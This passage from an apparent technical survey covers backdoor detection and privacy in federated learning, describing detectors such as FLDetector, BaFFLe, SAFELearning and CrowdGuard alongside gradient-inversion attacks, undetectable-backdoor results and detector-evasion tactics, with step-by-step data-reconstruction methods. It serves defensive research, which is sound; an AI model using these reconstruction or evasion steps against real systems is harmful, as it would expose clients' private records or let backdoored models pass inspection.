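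*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* tests its method against backdoors. The server runs each submitted model on 100 clean test examples per label and records the output vector for each example, which contains a score for every label. It then calculates the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of examples. The resulting table shows which inputs the model treats as similar. With ten labels, there are 1,000 examples and 499,500 pairs.

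Suppose there are only three test pictures, two of cats and one of a dog:

| Client | Cat 1 and cat 2 | Cat 1 and dog | Cat 2 and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The detector measures the distance between two clients as one minus the correlation between their rows. A and B are 0.001 apart, because both put the cats close together and the dog far away. A and C are 0.89 apart. Because the comparison does not match parameters one by one, the paper suggests it for clients with different architectures, although the main experiments use a single architecture for each task.

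The detector calculates a local outlier factor for each client, which compares how closely other clients surround it with how closely they surround its neighbours. The factor is about 1 inside a dense group, and the detector removes clients above 1.5. It then recalculates the factors, because nearby poisoned clients can make one another look normal until some of them are removed. If the average distance between the remaining clients is still above a limit set from early rounds, which the method assumes are free of attacks, the detector lowers the 1.5 threshold.

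The main tests used ten clients, up to four of them poisoned, on three image tasks and two text tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the false alarm rate was 1.4% with evenly spread data and 1.6% with uneven data. The corresponding miss rates were 0% and 0.6%. These rates come from few clients, since each task had 15 settings per type of data, which together contained 30 poisoned and 120 honest clients.

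Clean examples can expose a backdoor even when accuracy on them does not, because the output vectors contain more information than the winning label. A poisoned model can give the right answers and still produce a different pattern of scores. But the experiments may also have made the poisoned clients easier to find. In the image tasks, poisoned clients trained for ten passes over their data while honest clients trained for five, and the longer training could have changed their outputs. In the text tasks, all clients trained for one pass, but the attack reduced accuracy on clean examples. With 40% of clients poisoned and data spread evenly, accuracy on news topics was 55.5% with plain averaging and 79.9% with the detector.

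A separate test supports the idea that behaviour can reveal an attacker who disguises the parameters. On clothing images, the attacker kept its updates close to the honest average, and the detector still made no mistakes. The paper argues that an attacker who also imitated honest behaviour would have too little effect on the global model, but does not test this.

Error rates alone are a weaker signal. BaFFLe, an older method, checks whether the global model's errors on each label have changed suspiciously. In the same tests, attacks against it had an average success rate of more than 45%. It also checks only the combined model, so it cannot identify which client is poisoned.

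All these comparisons except DeepSight's need real examples. *SecureFed* (2025) proposes scoring submitted models on synthetic data, so the server would not have to collect real data. But a backdoor would stay inactive on synthetic inputs that lack the trigger, just as it does on ordinary test data.

### Predicting a client's next update

Comparing a client's update with its own past updates does not depend on other clients having similar data. KeTS compares them directly, which ignores that an honest client's update also changes when the global model changes. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the global model's changes.

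They assume that in each round client i reports gᵢ, the gradient of the error on its own data, and that the server moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The server predicts client i's report in round t as

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H (w(t) − w(t−1))

H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. It would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so FLDetector uses L-BFGS to estimate its effect from how the combined update changed as the global parameters moved over the last ten rounds. FLDetector applies the same estimate to every client.

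Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and a client's error is (w − c)², where c is the value of w that best fits the client's data. The gradient is then 2(w − c), and H is 2. Clients A, B and C are honest and have c = 1, 2 and 0. Client D also has c = 1, but it reverses the sign of its gradient before reporting it. The global parameter moves from 5 to 4.

| Client | Report at 5 | Report at 4 | Prediction if H = 2 | Mismatch | Prediction if H = 1 | Mismatch |
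|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| D | −8 | −6 | −10 | 4 | −9 | 3 |

With the correct H, only D's report differs from its prediction. But the server has to estimate H from combined updates that include D's. The mean of the four reports falls from 4 to 3 as the parameter falls by 1, so the server would estimate H as 1. The honest clients' reports would then differ from their predictions too, and D would stand out less. The median falls from 7 to 5, which gives the correct estimate of 2. This may be why FLDetector was more accurate in the experiments when the server used a robust rule such as the median instead of plain averaging.

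FLDetector divides each client's mismatch by the total for the round and averages the result over ten rounds. It then checks whether the scores form more than one group by comparing how tightly they cluster with how tightly random numbers would. If there is more than one group, k-means splits the clients into two groups. The server removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

This method can miss a client that follows the procedure on false data. Suppose the best value for client E's false data is 20. E reports −30 and then −32, exactly as the formula predicts, so its reports are consistent even though they are far from everyone else's. In a real network, false data will usually also change how the gradient responds to movement, so E might still have a mismatch, but it might not be large.

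Zhang and colleagues prove that poisoned clients have higher expected scores than honest ones. The proof holds only when the server uses plain averaging and small steps, all clients draw their data from the same source, and the attackers reverse their gradients as D does. The proof does not cover backdoors, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

In the experiments, 28% of the clients were poisoned and every client sent an update in every round. The handwritten digit and CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients each, and the FEMNIST experiments used 300. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters in which each client is a different writer. On FEMNIST, FLDetector detected every poisoned client under each of four attacks, with a false alarm rate between 0% and 20%.

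Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler scores. One uses the client's last report as the prediction, without correcting for the movement of the model, and the other uses only the length of the update. These are the false alarm and miss rates on CIFAR-10 with a server that uses the median:

| Attack | FLDetector | Last report as prediction | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 100% / 100% |
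| Backdoor without disguise | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 0% |
| Backdoor with the trigger split between clients | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 11% |
| Backdoor with values kept within a normal range | 15% / 7% | 15% / 32% | 67% / 18% |

Update length alone detected the undisguised backdoor as well as the full method did, so that result is no evidence that a client's history matters. The last row is better evidence, because correcting for the model's movement cut the miss rate from 32% to 7%. In the first row, length flagged the honest clients instead of the poisoned ones, presumably because the poisoned updates were shorter.

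A few missed clients can undo the benefit of detection. On handwritten digits with plain averaging, FLDetector caught 25 of the 28 clients that planted the undisguised backdoor, but also flagged 22% of the honest ones. After the server removed all the flagged clients and trained again, the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% without detection. When the server used the median, this backdoor worked only 0.5% of the time even without FLDetector.

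In another test, the attackers were active for 50 rounds out of every 100. Their scores rose quickly, and FLDetector could identify them about ten rounds after the attack began, but the scores returned to normal when they paused the attack. An attacker that moved its updates closer to the server's prediction lowered detection accuracy, but its backdoor also became less effective.

In the experiments, every client reports in every round, which avoids the practical problem of missing recent reports. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random each round, on average only one of those 10 also reported in the previous round. The server could use older reports for the others, but the model would have changed more since then, making the predictions less reliable. The formula also describes only one training step, whereas FedAvg clients usually take many before reporting.

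### What the inspector has to hold

All four detectors need each client's update separately and in the clear. Their other requirements differ:

| Detector | Inputs for running the models | Information from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | Three sets of 20,000 random inputs | None |
| LayerCAM-AE | One test picture | Each client's results from the last three rounds |
| Runtime detector | 100 clean examples per label | A distance limit from rounds without attacks |
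| FLDetector | None; it does not run the models | Each client's last update and scores, and ten rounds of changes in the global model and combined update |

Like FedMAST's client histories, LayerCAM-AE and FLDetector also depend on stable identities.

Running the models also takes time. DeepSight took about six minutes per round for 100 word-prediction models with 20 million parameters each, and almost all of that time went to running the models on random inputs. Rieger and colleagues note that the server could run these tests in parallel.

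### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Running a model on more inputs will not always expose a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that finishes in a realistic time. They consider a customer who outsources all training to a provider and receives a finished model.

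Their first result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A dishonest provider can then deliver a model that differs from the honest version on inputs the provider chooses, and an inspector who can only run the two models has no practical way to find even one such input. The second result holds even if the inspector can read all the parameters and has the training data, but it covers only certain simple models built on randomly drawn features and assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a realistic time.

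The theorems do not show that a client can send an undetectable poisoned update, because neither is about federated learning. A federated client has much less control than the provider. The server normally chooses the network's structure and starting parameters, and the backdoor has to survive averaging with other clients' updates.

If no efficient test could distinguish a client's poisoned update from the one it would have sent honestly, comparing it with other clients' updates would not help, because those updates would be the same in both cases. However, a guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable in a single model does not rule out the kind of resemblance that STAR-FL looks for between several poisoned clients with the same backdoor.

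## What the inspector must be able to see

Almost all the detectors described so far need more information than training does. The server can update the model using only the sum of the clients' updates. Anything else an inspector needs is privileged access, which operators often have good reasons to refuse.

### Six levels of access

| Level | What the inspector has | Detectors described so far |
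|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sum of all updates | BaFFLe |
| 2 | Sums over small groups of clients | None |
| 3 | Each update | Krum, MultiKrum, FLAME, AlignIns, DeepSight |
| 4 | Each update, tied to a lasting identity | KeTS, STAR-FL, FedMAST, FLDetector |
| 5 | A runnable model for each client, and reference data | LayerCAM-AE, the runtime detector |
| 6 | Measurements taken on the client's own device | None |

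The levels run roughly from least to most revealing, but a detector does not always need everything below its own level. For example, the runtime detector needs reference data but no lasting identities. Level 5 adds real data to run the clients' models on. DeepSight also runs the clients' models, but on random inputs, so it needs only level 3.

Level 6 covers whatever a device reports about its own training, such as the number of examples per label. FedAvg already uses one of these reports, the example count nₖ. A poisoned client can falsify them as easily as its update, unless protected hardware on the device attests to the program that produced them.

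In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) show what an inspector can do at level 1. They argue that nobody can keep poisoned updates out without inspecting individual updates, so they try only to detect that the combined model has gone wrong. In each round, randomly chosen clients test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The paper reports detection accuracy of up to 100% with a false-positive rate below 5%, measured per round rather than per client, although the later tests described above were much less favourable. When the vote goes against a model, the server discards all of that round's updates, including the honest ones.

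### Rebuilding training data from an update

Operators hide updates mainly because an update can reveal the data behind it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reviewed the methods for reconstructing training data and tested them on images. The most widely applicable method, gradient matching, needs only the update and the model:

1. The attacker starts with a random image x and a label y, which it can often work out from the update.
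2. It calculates the gradient that the model would produce for x and y.
3. It adjusts x to bring this gradient closer to the one the client sent, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

D(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x\*, y\*)) + λω(x)

Here x\* and y\* are the client's real image and label, L is the model's error, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. The term ω(x) penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

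Whether this works depends heavily on how the client trains:

| Condition | Easier to reconstruct | Harder to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | One step, then a report | Many steps before reporting |
| Examples in a step | Few, with different labels | Many, or with the same label |
| Images | Small | Large |
| Network | Simple and untrained | Complex and well trained |

Reconstructions from a batch of four CIFAR-10 images had a typical pixel error of roughly 8% of the brightness range when the labels were all different, and about 20% when they were all the same. Guo and colleagues prove that the possible error grows with the square root of the number of pixels and of the batch size, but their proof assumes that the attack objective has a single, well-behaved minimum, which is not generally true for neural networks.

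FedAvg makes the attack harder because the server sees only the combined effect of many training steps. On CIFAR-100, the best reconstruction under FedAvg had an error of about 17%, even though the attacker knew the client's training settings. Low-rank adapters, the small matrices that some clients train instead of a whole network, also leak data. Guo and colleagues reconstructed small images from them reasonably well, but not large ones.

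Some attacks use a generator, a model already trained to produce realistic images, so their output can look like a serious leak without being one. In one test, Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, and the generator still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object because it needed little more than the label.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about gradient matching. They consider an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. They judge reconstruction improbable in modern, performance-optimised image systems, even when the client trains on one image at a time. All three object detectors they tested also resisted the attack when clients trained in the usual mode. Their conclusion does not cover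 attackers who have a generator trained on similar data, and they leave open whether it holds for data other than images.

Another family of attacks calculates the data exactly. Suppose a network's first layer is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives the whole input, and that only example A = (0.2, 0.9) activates a particular unit. The gradient for that unit's weights is then A times some number c, and the gradient for its constant is c. If c is 0.5, the client reports (0.10, 0.45) and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives A.

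If two examples activate a unit, the division gives only a blend of them. Attackers have therefore altered the model so that most units respond to a single example. One method, Robbing the Fed, inserts an extra layer at the start of the network. When Guo and colleagues gave this layer 1,000 units, the method recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size they tried. It recovers fewer with a smaller layer. Guo and colleagues consider these attacks impractical because a client can notice the alteration. That protection is weaker when the company that runs the server also writes the client's software.

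*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) showed that the server may not have to alter anything. Suppose a second unit responds to both A and B = (0.6, 0.1), with multipliers of 0.3 and 0.4. Its gradients are (0.30, 0.31) and 0.7. The attacker already has A from the first unit and can calculate A's share of these gradients, (0.06, 0.27) and 0.3. Subtracting that share leaves (0.24, 0.04) and 0.4, and dividing the first by the second gives B. The attacker can use each recovered example to recover others in the same way.

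With this method, a server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. An earlier attack recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the network's parameters. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi assume that the client reports the gradient of a single step and that the network starts with a fully connected layer. FedAvg clients usually take many steps, and most image networks start with a different kind of layer. A fully connected first layer is more realistic for tables of patient or bank records, and the attack also recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular examples.

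The results do not contradict one another, since Valadi and colleagues tested only gradient matching. They show why an operator might not want to rely on the failure of today's attacks to protect its clients' privacy. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that reconstruction has already spread from single images to large batches, to text and to leakage that builds up over several rounds. Leakage over several rounds matters for level 4, because an inspector that can link a client's updates over time has more information from which to reconstruct the client's data.

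### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation keeps the inspector at level 1. In the best-known protocol, SecAgg (Bonawitz et al., 2017), each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The masks hide the individual updates but cancel in the sum.

Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 10. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 on 81, and clients 2 and 3 on 70. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −141 becomes 59.

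| Client | Update | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 40 + 81 = 123 | 23 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 − 40 + 70 = 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 − 81 − 70 = −141 | 59 |

The messages add up to 115, which becomes 15, the true sum. But the server cannot tell which client sent the 10. If client 1's update had been 10, client 3's had been 2, and their shared mask had been 73 instead of 81, the server would have received exactly the same three messages. In fact, any three updates that add up to 15 could have produced them. More computing power would not help, because the information is not in the messages. (Real clients generate long masks from short shared secrets, so their protection also depends on the attacker being unable to guess those secrets.)

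If the 10 is poisoned, the server cannot reject it, shorten it, or replace the mean with the median of 3. Secure aggregation therefore also blocks many defences that limit damage without identifying anyone. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the masks let an attacker submit any parameters without the server seeing them.

The protocol must handle clients that disconnect. If client 3 disappears before reporting, the other two messages add up to 56 instead of 5, because the masks 81 and 70 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each client splits its secrets into shares at the start and distributes them among the others. The server then collects enough shares to reconstruct the missing client's masks and subtracts them.

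But if client 3 was only slow and its message of 59 arrives later, the server can use the reconstructed masks to recover the 10. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the server reconstructs the private mask for clients that stayed and the pairwise masks for clients that dropped out. As long as it never gets both for the same client, it cannot uncover an individual update.

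*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that SecAgg less than doubles the amount of data sent. It tolerates losing up to a third of the devices, and it remains secure against an attacker who controls up to a third of them and sees everything on the server. A bigger problem is that every pair of clients shares a mask, and 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each client shares masks with only a few others, so the server's load grows only slightly faster than the number of clients rather than with the square of that number.

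A server that breaks the protocol can sometimes undo the protection that comes from summing the clients' updates. Guo and colleagues describe an attack called LOKI, in which the server sends each client a differently altered network so that it can separate their contributions within the sum. The sum also gives no protection when only two clients train together, because each can subtract its own update to find the other's. If one hospital's update was 2 and the sum was 5, the other's was 3.

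### What privacy noise does to the signal

Even a sum over many clients can reveal something about one of them. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. For any possible outcome of training, it guarantees that

P(outcome with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the client) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the trained model depends on any one client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has trained more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the tiny δ, one client can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at the lowest ε and nearly 900,000 times as likely at the highest.

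For those models, the server added the noise to the combined update. Noise added at this point does not affect an inspector that sees the individual updates, but it can hide small changes from one that sees only the published result.

Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds a little noise to its update before reporting it, and a private aggregation protocol combines the reports. An inspector examining single reports would face proportionally more noise than the average contains. For example, if nine clients have honest updates near 1, a tenth has a poisoned update of −2, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.95. But the poisoned update differs from an honest one by just one standard deviation of the noise in a single report, so it would not stand out, although an update of −509 would.

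In a large model, noise can shrink the cosines between updates almost to zero and still leave poisoned clients detectable. Suppose all honest updates are identical, with a million parameters and a length of 1, and a poisoned update points in the opposite direction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, which has a length of about 10, reduces the cosine between two honest updates from 1 to about 0.01 and changes the cosine between an honest and a poisoned update from −1 to about −0.01. A detector with a fixed cut-off would fail, but one that compares clients with one another could still separate them, because these cosines vary randomly by only about 0.001. With ten times as much noise, the expected difference between the cosines falls to 0.0002 while the random variation stays about the same, so a single pair of updates can no longer be used to tell honest from poisoned.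 Real honest updates also differ from one another, so detection would tolerate less noise than this calculation suggests.

Differential privacy can also limit the poisoning itself. If a backdoor would appear in 1% of training runs without a certain client, an ε of 0.994 allows it to appear in at most about 2.7% of runs with that client. An ε of 13.69 gives no useful limit. The guarantee holds only if something enforces a maximum length for each update. If the clients are supposed to shorten their own updates, a poisoned client can skip that step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this kind of privacy protection only partly reduced their attack and made the model less accurate at its main task.

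### What real systems let the server see

Federated learning systems on phones have gradually hidden more from their operators. Daly and colleagues at Google (2024) describe a first generation of systems in which a dishonest or compromised provider could analyse individual updates. Later systems could hide those updates through secure aggregation, which Google used to train Gboard language models and Android's text selection.

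Google has since replaced the earlier Gboard system with one that does not collect updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones now upload encrypted training data. Only programs that Google has published in advance can process the data, and they run in enclaves, hardware-protected areas that hide their contents from the server's operator.

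| System | What the phone sends | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Early phone systems, 2017–2020 | Its update | Individual updates, if it chooses to look |
| Systems with secure aggregation | A masked update | The sum |
| Meta's Papaya | Its update, for an enclave to combine | The combined update |
| Google's current Gboard system | Encrypted training data | Results that the published program releases |

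In the new Gboard system, phones upload data and a program in the enclave does the training, so a phone cannot send an invented update such as −509. An attacker can still upload false examples, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in a word-prediction experiment that poisoning only the data takes far more clients than sending invented updates.

Detectors that follow a client over time would also work poorly on phones. Daly and colleagues report that the old Gboard system let each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. At that rate, FedMAST would need at least 24 days to record the five appearances its spectral score requires, and FLDetector would need at least 54 days to average ten reports. The new system spaces each phone's contributions as far apart as possible because this improves the privacy guarantee.

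When the clients are hospitals or banks, by contrast, there are few of them, they know one another, and they usually stay for all of training, so an inspector could follow each one by name. Valadi and colleagues write that most deployed federated systems assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's update. This corresponds to level 4 when the clients are named institutions.

Such access can be hard to defend to a regulator. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract with difficulty, and the project was not extended. Secure aggregation could not have kept the providers' updates secret from each other, because there were only two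 providers. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided a project assesses its specific risks.

Networks that anyone can join over the internet are harder to classify because they may not have a central server. In fully decentralised training, clients send their parameters directly to one another, so every recipient can inspect them. If the training data are public, there is also less reason to hide the updates. But an open network may have no reliable identities, so an excluded attacker could return under a new name. Such a network could therefore offer levels 3 and 5 more easily than level 4.

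### What official guidance recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), written by its staff and the Spanish data protection agency, warns operators not to assume that updates are anonymous. It says reconstructing the original data will not be straightforward and may be impossible in most cases, but each operator has to assess the risk for its own system. The report does not set out official policy.

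It recommends guarding against poisoned data by looking for statistical anomalies in the updates that devices send, but it also recommends protecting confidentiality with cryptographic methods that never reveal those updates. It does not explain how an operator can do both.

The EDPS report also suggests three ways to check the quality of clients' data, and each needs a different level of access:

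- **Data statistics.** The server asks each client for statistics about its data, which is level 6.
- **Usefulness.** The server adds one client's parameters to the global model and checks whether the model improves. This requires level 5.
- **Distance.** The server measures how far each client's parameters moved during training, which requires level 3. The report warns that a large distance may indicate good data when clients have similar data and bad data when they do not.

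NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives security specialists a common vocabulary and a taxonomy of attacks, including those on federated learning, and discusses the limits of existing defences.

### Does either privacy or detection have to give way?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out the conflict in 2018. Secure aggregation, they argued, prevents the server from noticing an abnormal update or tracing it to a client. The argument has three steps:

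1. To protect privacy, a system must hide each client's update from the server.
2. To detect a poisoned client, the server must see its update.
3. A system must therefore give up either privacy or detection.

The first step is too general. Known attacks recover little from an update when the client trains a complex image network for many local steps, but a single-step gradient from a network with a fully connected first layer can reveal nearly everything. Even without reconstructing the data, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If all the records come from patients with one disease, membership alone reveals the person's diagnosis.

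Clients can also agree by contract to let the server see their updates. This may be reasonable for a group of hospitals, and it lets the server use most of the detectors described so far. But a contract does not stop an intruder who breaks into the server, and the patients whose data are at stake usually have not signed it. It also cannot replace the legal assessment that the EDPS report calls for. Millions of phone owners cannot negotiate such terms.

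The second step is correct for a server that has only one masked sum. In the example with 2, 3 and 10, no calculation could identify the client that sent 10. The server may learn more over several rounds, because it knows which clients took part in each. If three rounds produce suspicious models and only one client took part in all three, the server has reason to investigate that client. This works only if the poisoning is visible in the combined model and the client keeps taking part.

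A detector can examine updates without showing them to anyone. With ten clients and a million parameters, Krum bases its choice on 45 distances, one for each pair of clients, rather than directly on the ten million numbers in the updates. The conclusion in step 3 follows only if the clients want to hide their updates from the party that calculates those distances. An enclave or a cryptographic protocol could do the calculation instead and give the server only the result.

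## Inspecting updates without handing them to the server

A server that receives only the sum of all updates can check for poisoning by asking for sums over small groups, letting clients test the models, or running the detector in an enclave. It can also require a cryptographic proof that each update obeys a rule, or control the software that produces the update on the client's device. Each approach requires trust in a different party, and most miss attacks that a detector with full access might find.

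### Showing the server the sums of small groups

*SAFELearning* divides the clients into random groups each round and lets the server see roughly what each group contributed:

1. The server and the clients jointly generate a random identity for each client, which determines its group. Both sides commit to their random numbers before revealing them, so neither can choose who ends up together.
2. Each client adds two kinds of mask to its update. One kind cancels within the group. The other cancels only when the server adds up all the groups, and it covers only the lower digits.
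3. The server reads the leading digits of each group's sum and measures how far the group's average lies from the current global model.
4. If these distances vary much more than in recent rounds, the server replaces the most distant group's result with the current global model. It repeats this until the variation is normal.

Larger groups protect privacy better but dilute a poisoned update. Suppose honest updates average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one client in the group reports −2, which is 3 below the honest average:

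| Clients in the group | Shift in the group's average | Normal variation of a group's average | Shift divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

The shift shrinks in proportion to the group's size, but the normal variation shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that size. In the experiments, 1,000 clients formed 27 groups of about 37, so this update would be indistinguishable from normal variation. A report of −509 would still pull its group's average down to about −12.8. The method is therefore suited to detecting attackers who greatly enlarge their updates, and *SAFELearning* assumes that every effective backdoor attack must do this.

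When attackers struck near the end of training, the server detected them in every affected round in most tests and flagged no honest groups. With five attackers present from the start, it removed all of them after the first few rounds. But when the attackers outnumbered the groups, the server replaced most groups' results and training stalled.

If a flagged group of 37 contains one poisoned client, *SAFELearning* also discards the updates of the 36 honest ones. The server could narrow the search by comparing rounds, as it could with sums over all clients. If all 1,000 clients took part again in new random groups and the attacker's group was flagged again, an average of about 1.3 honest clients would have been in both flagged groups. After a third such round, the average number in all three would be about 0.05.

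The server must follow the protocol, and a trusted third party must verify identities so that an attacker cannot register thousands of fake clients. Clients exchange secrets mainly within their own groups, which keeps computation and communication low. With 1,000 clients, 100,000 parameters and 15% of clients dropping out, each client needed 0.2 seconds of computation and transferred 1.33 MB, while the server needed a little over three minutes.

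The privacy argument is weaker than the overhead figures. *SAFELearning* calculates how many leading digits of the group averages the server may see by setting two upper limits equal. These limit how far a client's update is likely to lie from the disclosed value, one for the group average and one for the global average. Equal limits do not prove that the two averages reveal the same amount of information, and the experiments included no attempt to reconstruct data from the groups' leading digits.

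### Letting clients judge the new global model

BaFFLe, the client vote proposed by Andreina and colleagues, needs no group sums. It works as follows:

1. The server sends the new global model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last 21 models it accepted.
2. Each client calculates two error rates per label: how many of its examples with that label the model gets wrong, and how many other examples the model wrongly gives that label.
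3. The client compares the latest change in these rates with the changes between earlier models. It uses the local outlier factor, as the runtime detector does.
4. If the latest change is unusually isolated, the client votes to reject. A threshold of five to seven such votes out of ten worked well.

On CIFAR-10, the clients' votes rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds and missed none of the attacks, though each test had only five runs with three attacks each. On handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack when clients compared the new model with about ten earlier ones, but caught them all with about twenty.

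The server does not have to trust any single client, but it needs enough honest clients to notice the attack. Andreina and colleagues found that up to half of the honest validators could misjudge a poisoned model. With three malicious validators among ten, an average of 3.5 honest ones would then vote correctly, just outnumbering the malicious ones. With four malicious validators, only three honest ones would vote correctly, and they would be outnumbered.

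The larger problem is that the server may have to reject many rounds, because the votes don't identify which clients are poisoned. If 10% of a large pool of clients are poisoned and the server draws ten per round, 65% of rounds contain at least one poisoned client. Even if BaFFLe detected poisoning perfectly, it would reject all these rounds and leave the attackers in the pool. The server must also send each selected client about 200 MB of earlier models, though Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB.

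BaFFLe can work only if the backdoor disturbs the model's errors on ordinary inputs. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against an attacker that kept its model close to normal, and the backdoor still worked on 80% of triggered inputs. They concluded that clients should test each submitted model separately and look inside the network instead of only at its outputs.

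### Testing each model in an enclave

In CrowdGuard, clients test one another's models on their own data, which would normally expose every model to every client. To prevent this, the server and all clients use enclaves to run the code that handles the models. Before sending anything, each side uses remote attestation, a hardware-backed check that the other's enclave is genuine and runs the expected program. Each client then sends its encrypted model to the server's enclave, which forwards it to the other clients' enclaves for testing.

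A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and a backdoor may change the hidden layers even when the final answers stay the same. Each client's enclave therefore compares the layers:

1. It runs the global model and every submitted model on the client's own examples and records the output of each layer.
2. For each submitted model and layer, it measures the distance between that output and the global model's. It uses both the cosine distance and the ordinary distance.
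3. It divides each distance by the corresponding distance for the client's own model, which it assumes to be honest.
4. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, but keeps the original sign. It then averages the values separately for each label.
5. It reduces all these values to one number per model with principal component analysis.

Suppose a client's own training moved a layer's output by 0.20. A model that moved it by 0.22 has a ratio of 1.1, and squaring the ratio's distance from 1 gives 0.01. A model that moved it by 0.40 has a ratio of 2, which gives 1. The second ratio is ten times as far from 1, but its final value is 100 times as large, so squaring makes large differences stand out.

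The enclave then examines how the models' numbers are distributed around the median. If no model is poisoned, the distances above and below the median should be similar. Statistical tests compare the two sets of distances by average, spread and overall distribution, and a separate check looks for single outliers. If any test finds a significant difference, the enclave divides the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the tests on the rest. Repeating the tests can reveal several different backdoors in the same round.

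Each client sends a list of votes on all the models. A malicious client can still corrupt its votes by giving its own enclave false test data. The server's enclave therefore sorts the lists into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group and adopts the most common list in the larger one. This requires a majority of honest clients.

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and raised no false alarms in almost all their experiments. In the standard test, 9 of 20 clients were poisoned, and each client's data was concentrated on certain labels. CrowdGuard also worked when ten clients each had pictures with a different label, which would be difficult for most outlier detectors. The exception was the first round after a random start. They write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but their results table implies that it rejected every model.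 The experiments used only small images, and the researchers themselves designed the attacks that adapted to the defence.

Checking 20 models inside an enclave took each client an average of 29.5 seconds, including 19.7 seconds to run the models. The same check took 18.1 seconds on the processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. These times are short compared with training a large network, but traffic grows quickly with the number of clients. With 20 clients, each receiving the other 19 models, the server sends 380 models per round. With 1,000 clients, it would send 999,000. Rieger and colleagues suggest using only some clients as testers, but a random selection might not have an honest majority.

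Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave hardware from their analysis. But published attacks have extracted models and cryptographic keys from enclaves, so a client with full control of its machine might be able to read other clients' models.

### Proving that an update is short

With a cryptographic proof, the server can check that an update obeys a rule without seeing the update. The most common rule is a limit on the update's norm. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation with masks.

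The client first commits to each number in its update. The commitment hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can also combine commitments. For example, it can turn commitments to 2, 3 and 10 into a commitment to their sum, 15, without learning any of the three numbers.

The client then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed numbers meet a condition and reveals nothing else about them. RoFL supports a limit on each parameter and a limit B on the length of the whole update. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

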